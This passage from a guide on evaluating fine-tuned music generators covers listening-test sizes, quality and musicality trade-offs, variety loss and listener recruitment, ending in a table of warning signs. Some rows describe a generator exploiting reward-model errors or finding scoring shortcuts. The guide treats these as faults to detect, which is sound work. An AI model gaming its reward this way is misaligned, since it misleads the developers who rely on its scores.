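To detect a 60% preference, the developer would need 37 listeners making ten judgments each, or 370 judgments in total. With 40 judgments each, 24 listeners would be enough, but the total would rise to about 950. Recruiting more people is therefore usually a better use of listening time than giving each person more clips. Similarly, *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) found that in synthetic speech tests with fewer than about 40 listeners and 40 recordings, adding listeners improved the reliability of the system rankings more than adding recordings did.

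The analysis of the test results should account for differences between listeners and between prompts, as Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend. They also point out that an interval that includes zero difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good. A small test that finds no preference is therefore poor evidence that tuning did no harm.

### What a test of single clips misses

A single question about overall preference can hide a trade-off between sound quality and musicality. When Huang and colleagues asked about the two separately, people gave the same answer to both in only 61% of pairs. A tuned generator could win on overall preference because it sounds cleaner, even if its melodies have got worse. It could also win because it is louder. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that differences in volume affect how natural speech seems, and music tests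 should match volumes too.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (Silveira, Morais and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for more specific questions. The researchers collected 284 questions and rating criteria from music generation papers at one conference and removed near-duplicates. The remaining 57 fell into six groups: rhythm, melody, audio, composition, structure and lyrics. The groups are based on a language model's measure of similar wording, so they show what researchers ask about, but listeners may not perceive six separate qualities. Harmony didn't form its own group, but a developer working on accompaniment should still ask about it. Only five of the 150 papers had working links to their questionnaires, which makes it hard for others to repeat the tests.

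A 30-second clip can't show whether a three-minute song develops or ends well. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that long-range structure has no standard metric, so automatic measures don't yet solve this problem. Tests of a song generator should therefore include at least some complete songs.

Loss of variety is even easier to miss. Suppose a tuned generator puts the same drum fill in 20% of its clips. A listener who hears seven clips has a 42% chance of hearing the fill at least twice, and might not remember it. With 30 clips, the chance is 99%. To test for this, the developer can play a listener two unlabelled sets of ten clips, one from each generator, and ask which set is more varied and which generator they would rather keep using. Some sets should use ten different prompts and others a single prompt repeated ten times, because a generator can lose variety across prompts or within one.

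A small group of listeners with similar tastes may all enjoy a polished pop sound that fans of other genres would find intrusive. Modrzejewski and colleagues advise reporting how listeners were recruited, how much musical training they had and whether any were also authors of the study. If the generator covers many genres, the developer should recruit people who know those genres and report their results separately.

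### Warning signs

The table combines evidence on music, text and images. Nobody has tested these diagnoses as a set, and several causes can occur together.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while held-out judges level off or fall | The generator is exploiting the reward model's errors | Return to the last checkpoint before they separated, and have listeners judge the highest-scoring clips made since |
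| Quality scores rise while prompt fit falls | The reward gives too little weight to the prompt | Reject clips below a minimum prompt fit, then retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| The reward falls on new prompts | Overfitting, unstable training or too many rounds of self-training | Lower the learning rate, use more prompts or stop after an earlier round |
| Variety falls while individual clips still score well | The reward judges one clip at a time | Stop, then try adding real recordings, a discriminator or a reward for whole sets |
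| One distance improves and another worsens | The encoders or formulas respond to different features, or there are too few clips | Generate more clips and listen before drawing a conclusion |
| Every distance worsens but listeners prefer the result | The reference set is unsuitable, or the generator has become better but narrower | Check variety and try a more suitable reference set |
| The highest-scoring clips share an odd sound, silence or a failed ending | The generator has found a specific shortcut | Add a rule or detector for that fault, and score the same clips with the fault removed |
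| Automatic judges improve but listeners show no preference | The judges share an error, or the listening test is too small | Check the interval, then add listeners or ask about separate qualities |
| Listeners like single clips but tire of a longer set | The generator repeats itself across outputs | Compare whole sets, and choose an earlier checkpoint if it is more varied |
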